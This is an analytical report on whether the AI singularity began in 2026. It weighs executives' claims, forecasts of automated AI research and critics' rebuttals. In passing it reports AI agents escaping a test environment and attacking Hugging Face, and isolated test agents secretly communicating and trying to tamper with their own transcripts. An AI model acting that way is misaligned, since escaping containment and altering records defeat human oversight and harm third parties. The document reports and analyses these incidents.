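Some people who build AI systems think such a burst has already started. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that a "takeoff" had begun. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, announced the singularity in January 2026, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did so in October before an audience of economists and bankers. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) lists all three, along with the founders of the payments company Stripe and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Stripe's founders told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, while Hassabis places humanity only in its "foothills". Altman, Musk and Clark each rely mainly on a different test.

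### Altman's gradual takeoff

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a 10 June post on his personal blog, Altman (2025) declared that humanity was "past the event horizon" and close to building digital superintelligence. He added that so far it was much less weird than he had expected. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, explains that AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

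As evidence, Altman cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive. He argued that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or even a month, they might find better algorithms and new kinds of computing hardware, and AI would then improve even faster. He acknowledged that this was not a machine rewriting its own code unaided, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

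That is a weaker form of the self-improvement test, because people still do the research. Compilers also made programmers far more productive, and no intelligence explosion followed. AI would be different if the productivity gain grew with each generation of systems, but a single estimate from 2025 can't show whether it does.

Kahn found some support for Altman in an experiment by the start-up Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune. Their "Darwin Gödel Machine" was a coding agent that repeatedly changed its own code and retook a test. Over 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a common coding test, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent did improve itself, but only by changing the tools and procedures around a language model. It didn't train a better model, and the process covered only a small part of AI research.

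Altman's other main argument in the essay is that the change is gradual. "From a relativistic perspective, the singularity happens bit by bit", he wrote in a passage quoted by TechRadar. He seems to be alluding to black holes. A traveller who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the event horizon, while a distant observer never sees the traveller cross. Similarly, people might find each year of AI progress fairly ordinary even if historians later see a break.

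The analogy also implies that, if humanity is in the traveller's position, Altman could not have known in June 2025 that it was past the horizon. No instrument the traveller carried could detect the crossing, because the position of the horizon depends on which light will eventually escape.

Altman's gentle transition is closer to Kurzweil's version of the singularity than Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) suggests in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts it with an unmistakable break in Kurzweil's version, but Kurzweil's curve is smooth, and Altman also wrote of a "long arc of exponential technological progress" and a slow merger of people with machines.

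Altman made the claim again on the *Relentless* podcast, in an episode Asia Times dates to 25 July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. A decade earlier, he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to live to see it. The remarks Quiroz-Gutierrez reports describe how the moment felt to Altman and contain little new evidence. However, one of his earlier forecasts has held up well. In the 2025 essay, he predicted that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model, although Kahn notes that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them.

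### Musk and superhuman performance

Musk has made the claim more often and with less argument. On 4 January 2026, according to the personal blog Pa Rock's Ramble (2026), he posted a single sentence on X: "We have entered the Singularity." In a podcast that LaPresse (2026) reported three days later, he said that better algorithms, chips and data were making AI grow exponentially, and he described the singularity as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon".

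Later in January, Musk reacted to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On the 30th, Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, posted that "we're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah." The next day he called it "just the very early stages" and added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. The true share is about one part in twenty trillion, but his statement was also true in 1950, so it is not evidence that the singularity has begun. Ma (2026) cautions in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that people may have written some of Moltbook's most sensational posts, or prompted bots to write them.

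In July, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances. The post mentioned that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes what may be the same message, with the added claim that AI "is already superhuman at many things". Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disputed the significance of the attack, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents had not set their own goals or sustained themselves. They were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

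The strongest statement came from Elon Musk, who wrote on 22 November, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Musk named no model and gave no evidence in his post (El Cronista, 2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

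Musk relies on the test of whether machines exceed people across intellectual work. His July wording falls short because it covers only "many things", not the whole range, and even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. His November wording would meet the test if it were true. He announced the singularity before any of his evidence appeared, though that evidence improved greatly over the year, from a forum where AI agents talk to each other to a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years.

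Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a fuller argument on the same day. According to Mint's summary, he thinks the proof shows machine reasoning overtaking the best human experts, and that the remaining obstacles are specialist knowledge, infrastructure and experiments. AI could then automate AI research. That would connect superhuman performance to the self-improvement loop, but the need for experiments could stop that loop.

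### Clark and the pace of science

In issue 480 of his weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. By the summer of 2026, he was already writing about getting "deeper into the singularity". He gave his full argument on 17 October in a lecture, *Inside the Event Horizon*, at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, and said that 2026 had provided convincing evidence that the singularity had begun.

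Clark started from the problem that ideas are getting harder to find. AI could change that because a company can copy an artificial researcher instantly, while training a human one takes decades. He asked what would happen if the world's roughly 10 million scientists directed a billion virtual ones, or ten billion.

A billion AI assistants would give each human scientist 100. If each assistant produced one result a week, the scientist would have 20 results to check every working day. Scientists could fall behind in this way even if the machines were no smarter than people.

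Clark cited progress on long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment as evidence that AI can do frontier science. The same general-purpose models do most of this work. He also cited rising scores on two difficult tests. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, rose from 8 per cent in January 2025 to 67.7 per cent. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 94 per cent.

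His most striking example was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra initially scored in the high eighties. The physicist Suvrat Raju wrote that the experts found subtle errors in their own calculations after the models repeatedly rejected some of their answers. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. This is good evidence that the model exceeds most physicists at such problems. It is weaker evidence that Clark's own definition has been met, because the experts could follow the corrections once they knew where to look.

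Clark argued that scientific breakthroughs require creativity, so a system that can make them should also do well in many other domains, including AI research. He cited an Anthropic projection in which US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks alone and businesses adopt it quickly. US output was a little over $30 trillion in 2025. The projection implies growth of about 7.5 per cent a year. The recent rate was roughly 5 per cent before adjusting for inflation, or 2 to 3 per cent after, and the right comparison depends on whether the projection is adjusted. Either way, such growth would be remarkable for a rich country, but far short of the runaway growth associated with a singularity.

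### The strongest joint version

Together, these statements make a better argument than any of the three men makes alone. It starts with Altman's point that a singularity need not look sudden to the people living through it. That fits Vinge's soft takeoff and the growth model, in which runaway growth at first looks much like ordinary exponential progress. So it is poor evidence against the singularity having begun that life in 2026 feels mostly normal.

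The self-improvement loop can begin while people are still part of it. Axios notes that people still choose research goals, check results and run the computing infrastructure. Even if people made every major decision, development would be accelerating if each generation of models shortened the time needed to build the next.

In some early cases, people do much less of the work of building AI models. Clark says a single researcher at the start-up Mirendil trained a language model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing power. He thinks that a year earlier, this would have required at least ten people. Mirendil expects its models to help build the next one, but says it has not reached fully autonomous self-improvement.

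Several of the signs that Vinge listed in 1993 are also visible. Clark says AI systems are now more capable than the vast majority of software engineers, which would count as the automation of high-level work. Vinge expected radical ideas to become commonplace, and Clark finds it becoming "unremarkable" for computers to extend human knowledge. His example is a system that, by its third day of work, proved a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. Other creative people may also be running into the wall that Vinge described for science-fiction writers. Kahn reports that after OpenAI released its mathematical papers, some mathematicians questioned the point of continuing. A physics student in Tokyo asked Clark which experiments people should still do themselves.

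One of Vinge's signs was that the singularity would surprise the researchers who caused it, but Altman and Clark have been announcing it to the press and the IMF. His other signs are suggestive at best, because he already thought he saw one of them, the faster spread of ideas, in 1993, and ordinary automation could produce most of them. They are stronger evidence when combined with measured progress in AI.

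On this view, AI already does part of the work of improving AI, outperforms experts in several fields, and produces some results faster than people can absorb them. All three trends are strengthening, and 2026 is early in the transition that Vinge described.

### What the argument must assume

The claim that the singularity has begun depends on a forecast. A year of rapid progress is the start of a singularity only if the later stages follow, and it could instead be a burst that ends when laboratories run short of computing power for experiments. Clark himself treats the full loop as still to come and uncertain. In May 2026, he gave odds of more than 60 per cent that AI would be capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts AI-assisted Nobel discovery within a year* (2026).

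The argument also assumes that success in mathematics and theoretical physics will carry over to other work. Clark's appeal to creativity is plausible, but those fields are unusual because people or computers can check many answers without running an experiment. His newsletter also reports weaker results on other tasks. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, which tests what people infer from pictures and videos, such as whether another book will fit on a shelf, people score 93.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scores 53.6. On tasks that continue while the model thinks, such as games and online auctions, Astra succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Models that use a lot of reasoning get close to 70 or 80 per cent when the task pauses while they think.

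Altman's gradual version of the singularity needs to be falsifiable. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation starts while people are in control and life seems normal, each new capability can count as another sign of it. No critic could then point to a year in which the singularity had not begun. Altman could fix this by naming a result that would change his mind, such as two consecutive generations of models that did not speed up research any further.

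The speakers also disagree about whether people can still stop AI development. Musk calls the singularity a point of no return. Clark told the IMF that people should "pace or otherwise control" the technology's development, which makes sense only if they still can. A version of the claim that they could all accept would have to leave out irreversibility, and the comparison to an event horizon is much weaker without it.

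### What the speakers know and what they gain

Altman, Musk and Clark can see systems before the public does. In late July, when Altman made his podcast remark, OpenAI was about to brief officials in Washington on its unreleased model, Astra. The company said Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios. By October, outside physicists were testing the model, so part of Altman's advantage lasted only a few months. But outsiders can't verify Clark's claim that Anthropic's researchers produce almost 10 times as much code as in the company's first four years, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

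People with similar access also describe the situation differently. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", and an exponential curve never reaches a singularity. Musk's forecasts have also been unreliable despite his inside knowledge. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when that did not happen.

All three have something to gain. Musk's January podcast coincided with xAI closing a $20 billion funding round, and Electrek sees his AI claims as an attempt to tie Tesla to the enthusiasm for AI while its car sales fall. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in Faster, Please!, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", and *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), in Ars Technica, compares many of his statements to sales pitches. The blogger thezvi makes almost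 the opposite complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that Altman is reassuring people about a technology that will go badly by default. An AI company can profit from seeming powerful and from seeming safe, so it is hard to say which way Altman's interests bias him.

Clark's position is mixed as well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that Anthropic's public warnings reinforce the brand it has built as the responsible laboratory, but concludes that this does not make its admission about self-improving AI "less real". Clark also argues for rules that would bind his own employer. The day before his lecture, he complained that his children's toys face more regulation than "the literal superintelligence I work on", as KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026) reports. Musk praised a rival's result in November. A simple sales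 motive does not explain either statement, although a general belief in superintelligence raises the value of every AI company.

One way to weigh these claims is to ask how likely the speakers would be to make them if they were false. Suppose the head of an AI company would be 90 per cent likely to announce the singularity if it had begun and 60 per cent likely if it had not. A listener who had put the chance that it had begun at 20 per cent should then raise it to about 27 per cent. Two more such announcements add less evidence than they seem to, because all three speakers are reacting to many of the same results and each means something slightly different by "singularity".

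Their motives do not make the evidence false. The physicists' errors were errors whoever publicized them, and the validity of a computer-checked proof does not depend on the honesty of the company that announces it. Their access helps them report what new models have recently done, but it gives them no special authority over what "singularity" means and is only of limited help in predicting whether the progress will continue.

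## The case that the singularity has not begun

Some people who say the singularity has not begun expect it soon, perhaps in 2027. Others think the idea misdescribes AI so badly that no date could be right. Both groups disagree with Altman and Musk, but they would interpret new evidence differently. If a company announced next spring that its models were building their successors unaided, the first group would say the singularity had begun, while much of the second would call it only faster engineering.

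### Foothills and first stirrings

Demis Hassabis said in May 2026 that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* groups him with Altman and Musk, but the natural reading of his phrase is that progress is already accelerating and the fastest change is still to come. He doesn't say how far off that change is, so his claim would be hard to prove wrong.

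Nick Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence is still the usual one, told Business Insider that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, according to The Week. He compared a current system to a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". An engineer who works on a laboratory's training code for a month learns which tests mislead and which shortcuts cause trouble later. A model can write such things down and reread them, but the notes have to fit into the limited text it can consider at once, and much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words.

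This gap need not stop the self-improvement loop. A company can put records of one model's work into the training data of the next, so the new model starts with some of the experience that the old one could not keep. Learning then happens in steps of several months, which is slow for an employee but may be fast enough for each generation to improve on the last. The gap probably matters more within a long research project, where good judgement depends on remembering what went wrong earlier.

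Bostrom also uses Altman's comparison with a traveller who crosses a black hole's event horizon without noticing, and he accepts that people may never know exactly when they entered the singularity. If he is right, showing that the singularity has not begun is as hard as showing that it has.

### A threshold that AI has not reached

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues describe what would have to happen before an intelligence explosion could begin. The colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. They define an explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Fast progress alone does not meet this definition, and they describe the last few years as "rapid but largely steady".

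Chan and colleagues rely on the same feedback loop as the growth model, in which better AI systems add to the research workforce that builds the next ones. They expect companies to automate AI research before most other work because AI research happens almost entirely on computers and much of it has clear measures of success. The commercial reward is also large, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's.

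The estimate of the size of an automated workforce starts with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day, roughly 10 trillion. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. If the second figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be as low as 2 million or as high as 200 million. The estimate also assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, which may be optimistic, since developers often get better answers by letting a model generate more text.

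Whether such a workforce would set off an explosion depends on the conditions in the growth model, above all the returns to research and the computing power that experiments need. Chan and colleagues add a possible shortage of data. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this problem by having models learn from their own successful attempts. The same approach might work in AI research, because an agent can change code and soon see whether a model trains better, but it would be slower in biology, where a test may take months in a laboratory.

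The paper concludes that productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", though newer systems are probably getting close. The threshold comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' work on the economics of the loop. AI reaches it when its own contribution would keep progress accelerating even if human staff and computing power stopped growing. This is a much stricter test than whether AI speeds up research. Suppose AI tools doubled a laboratory's rate of progress, and the laboratory then stopped hiring and buying chips. If progress settled at the new rate, or slowly fell, the laboratory would still be below the threshold.

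A month after the paper appeared, Jack Clark, one of its authors, said in a lecture at the IMF meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. His claim is compatible with the paper, because his definition of the singularity does not require a self-sustaining loop. But a listener could easily have thought he meant that such a loop had begun, which the paper denies.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish an explosion in AI from a transformation of everything else. They write that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would still need unusual materials, and companies would still have to comply with regulations.

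### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Clark's colleague and Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the loop has started but is incomplete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because progress had sped up since about the summer as models became better at helping to build the next generation. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he also said this self-improvement is not yet fully autonomous.

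His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to study how current models go wrong.

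Musk answered the essay with "Dario is right", although he had called the singularity a point of no return.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that today's AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future, according to an unfriendly summary, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In January he had written that this point "may be only 1–2 years away", in a passage Lockwood reproduces in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. The earliest date in that estimate has not yet arrived.

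As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this offer extremely small. He supposes that six more generations of the company's models might follow once full self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require a longer one. Still, Anthropic warns more loudly than any other company about the self-improvement loop, and it has so far proposed to slow it only slightly.

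### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the best-known forecasts of short AI timelines. Its scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, coding agents would speed up AI research in 2027, pass human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

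The group then changed its mind twice. Its revised model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. In January 2026, the forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project reported that little had changed.

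The large jump came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

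The earlier milestones are defined by a choice between AI and human workers. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. A company could reach either milestone while its human staff still contribute a great deal, and the Automated Coder in particular could arrive well before AI can run a software project alone.

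The main reason for the jump was a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues interpret it as showing that AI had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4 per cent chance by November. They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

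- extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, in a straight line gave July or September 2027;
- extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027;
- extending reports by staff of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028;
- keeping only those runs of the group's own model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027.

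These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since most rely on figures from one company or on METR's study of it. The model behind the February date may also be wrong, because it gave less than a 4 per cent chance to something that then seemed to happen. Keeping only the model's fastest runs does not correct whatever was wrong with it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and said that errors were possible but unlikely to change the main result.

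Other forecasters revised their dates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that people who revised their dates after METR's study had ignored months of similar reports from the companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on a "reasonable chance" of a world in which AI kills very large numbers of people or a government falls within six months. The article calls such dates outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme dangers in a few years.

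In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the data behind forecasts of short timelines. Forecasters often rely on a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. Naam finds that on real tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for faulty tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

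The gap is a factor of 33, or only about five doublings, so the forecasts could still hold. If the horizon on real work doubled every three months, as Chan and colleagues report the benchmark horizon has recently done, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 15 months. Naam's other finding is stronger evidence against the forecasts. Between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly than they require. That is a short period at a single company, and researchers may give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some progress. But if the slow growth continues through 2027, the short-timeline forecasts will fail.

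Forecasts from outside this circle are quite different. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Both dates assume AGI comes before 2100. Ray Kurzweil kept to his old dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

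| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI capable of fully autonomous research and development | More than 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028 |
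| Kurzweil, 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | People merge with AI and greatly multiply their intelligence | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Definitions explain part of the spread. Kurzweil's two dates are 16 years apart because they are for different events. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master one kind of work, whereas the Institute's AGI also has to master the work of lawyers, accountants and head teachers. The Institute also asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it was built. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Because that phrase is vague, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to give it a testable definition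 before judging the forecast unlikely to come true.

But definitions can't explain the whole gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as demanding a milestone as the Institute's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues think it might arrive more than 20 years before the panel's median. The Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's study, and some members may have changed their forecasts since. The rest of the gap seems to be a real disagreement about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to automating everything else. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, though the definition didn't change. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, found that even two South African experts who agreed on the test disagreed on whether it had been met.

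### A model that cannot rewrite itself

Six days after Altman's podcast remark, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter rejected it in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They take Vinge's singularity to have two features, repeated machine self-improvement and greater-than-human intelligence, and they think today's systems have neither.

Their technical argument is that a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed when training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face was identical before and after the attack and learned nothing from it. To make a model smarter, a company needs another training run, which requires new data that people have curated, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy.

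However, Good's loop only requires a machine to design a better one, not to alter itself. A model with fixed weights can write training code, invent practice problems, run experiments and compare the results, and the company can then train a successor that does these jobs better. Human researchers also build better models without altering their own brains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as recursive self-improvement and says some version of it "already operates today".

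Riemer and Peter accept that models generate training data and write code for the software around them, but object that people start every one of these loops. That is true, but people could start every loop and still do less of the work each year. A laboratory in which a manager approves one training run a month while AI does everything else would still fit their description. Both they and their critics need evidence about whether the human share of the work is staying large or shrinking, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

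Riemer and Peter also say that AI systems have no goals of their own. An agent's goal is text outside the model, which the surrounding software feeds back in at every step, and the agent stops when that software stops. But an intelligence explosion does not need machines with their own goals. A company that wants a better model will supply the goal, and the growth equation does not depend on what the researchers want.

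The point about goals is a stronger answer to people who took the Hugging Face attack for an awakening than to people who worry about control. Riemer and Peter call the idea of an awakening "anthropomorphic seduction" and blame OpenAI's poor security for the attack. But Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 agents that were meant to complete security tests in isolation from one another communicated on a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Pursuing borrowed goals still led the agents to behave in ways their developers had not intended.

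### Is there a ladder to climb?

Riemer and Peter also object to the word "surpass". Human intelligence belongs to a living body that learns by acting and has to eat, sleep and get along with others. An AI model has no such body or needs, yet it outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code. They say the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute", because people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale.

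They are right that abilities do not line up on one scale, so it is hard to say that machines have exceeded people in general while they still fail at things children can do. This also makes some forecasts less trustworthy. One of Lifland and colleagues' methods extrapolates from how much more research help AI gives with each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The extrapolation could mislead if a point gained in mathematics differs from a point gained in planning.

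Comparing machines with people does not require a single scale, though. If a machine did better than the best person at each task on a long list, it would be ahead however anyone weighted the tasks. The forecasters' definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI uses this kind of comparison. Chalmers's argument requires even less, because it can start from a single self-amplifying ability. A machine could have such an ability, such as being very good at designing its successor, even if it were very bad at other tasks, such as comforting a child.

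### Marcus and Huang on an undefined claim

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that the executives announcing the singularity had not defined it. The complaint applies to Musk's posts and Altman's remark on the podcast, but not to Clark, who gives a definition. Clark's definition is so different from Vinge's, however, that Marcus might reasonably question his use of the same word.

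In the remarks quoted by The Week, Marcus also considers several possible meanings of "singularity" and rejects each. The age of abundance that Peter Diamandis and Musk have promised has not arrived. Technology has not grown beyond human control, he says, because "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". He also points to the "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. He doubts that future generations will pick out one moment as the singularity, and says that if they do, the moment will not fall in this decade.

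The rehiring counts against any claim that machines already exceed people across intellectual work. It is much weaker evidence about self-improvement, since AI could be unreliable with angry customers and still be excellent at testing changes to training code. Marcus is right that people can physically shut the systems down, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But he adds that people keep the systems running "mainly because of greed", which is a reason to doubt that they would shut them down. Each company might be able to stop but unwilling to do so alone. Amodei has proposed coordination among companies to address this problem.

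Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, dismissing talk of the singularity and of AI becoming conscious as speculative and "made up". Combining the two subjects weakens his point, because neither Chalmers's argument nor the September paper depends on consciousness. Huang is right that the later stages are speculative, as the people who forecast them mostly admit. His interests, like Altman's, could bias him in either direction, since Nvidia sells more chips when people believe superintelligence is coming, but governments that fear it might restrict those chips.

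### LeCun's cars and robots

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the industry is scaling up the wrong kind of system. When he replied to Musk in November that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, he was summarizing an argument he has made for years. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies have worked on driverless cars for well over a decade, using enormous amounts of data. No robot can yet do the housework a ten-year-old can do without much instruction.

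LeCun attributes the difference to the data language models learn from. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That amounts to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The child has learned from this visual data how objects fall, break and disappear behind one another. Text describes the physical world in little detail, and LeCun wants systems that learn to predict the physical consequences of actions.

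The comparison slightly overstates the child's visual data, since neighbouring moments of vision are nearly identical and contain much less new information than the raw figure suggests. Driverless taxis also carry passengers in several cities, so the gap has narrowed. More importantly, a laboratory can improve a language model without a robot. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work to be automated because it happens on computers. They also accept that AI could become superhuman at research while remaining poor at handling objects.

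LeCun's argument is stronger for the parts of the loop that depend on work outside a computer. Making more chips requires factories, and testing a drug requires tissue and patients. The slow learning he describes could also matter within AI research if artificial researchers needed thousands of examples to master each new kind of problem and human researchers needed three. The recent results in mathematics make that less likely for problems whose answers a computer can check, but they are much weaker evidence about how well AI can choose which problems to study.

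### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a full alternative to the singularity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting organisations to adopt those products. Methods can advance in a few months, but adoption takes far longer because organisations have to change how they work, laws have to change, and people have to learn what the technology does badly.

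Electric power took about 40 years to substantially raise factory productivity. Owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors and left everything else in place. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which required new buildings and workers with different training.

In medicine and other dangerous fields, caution slows adoption further, often for good reason. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in an independent one. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting patients doctors already knew were ill.

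In February 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and four colleagues published *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a closer look at why AI agents disappoint their users. They measured whether agents give the same result when they repeat a task, cope with small changes in its wording, know when they are likely to be wrong, and avoid serious damage when they fail. Across 14 models, large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. If an agent handles nine out of ten payments correctly but a bank can't tell which one will go wrong, the bank still has to check them all.

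Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, expressed a similar view in January 2026. HotNews.ro quotes him as saying that "enormous inertia" in the real world would delay complete social change, and that many forecasters had moved their dates later as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was. Some have since moved their dates earlier again, but mainly because of evidence from inside AI companies, where there is much less inertia.

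The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies don't have to persuade a hospital board or rebuild a factory before they use a new model in their own research. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use an improved system to help build the next one almost immediately. A self-improvement loop could therefore run well ahead of the wider economy.

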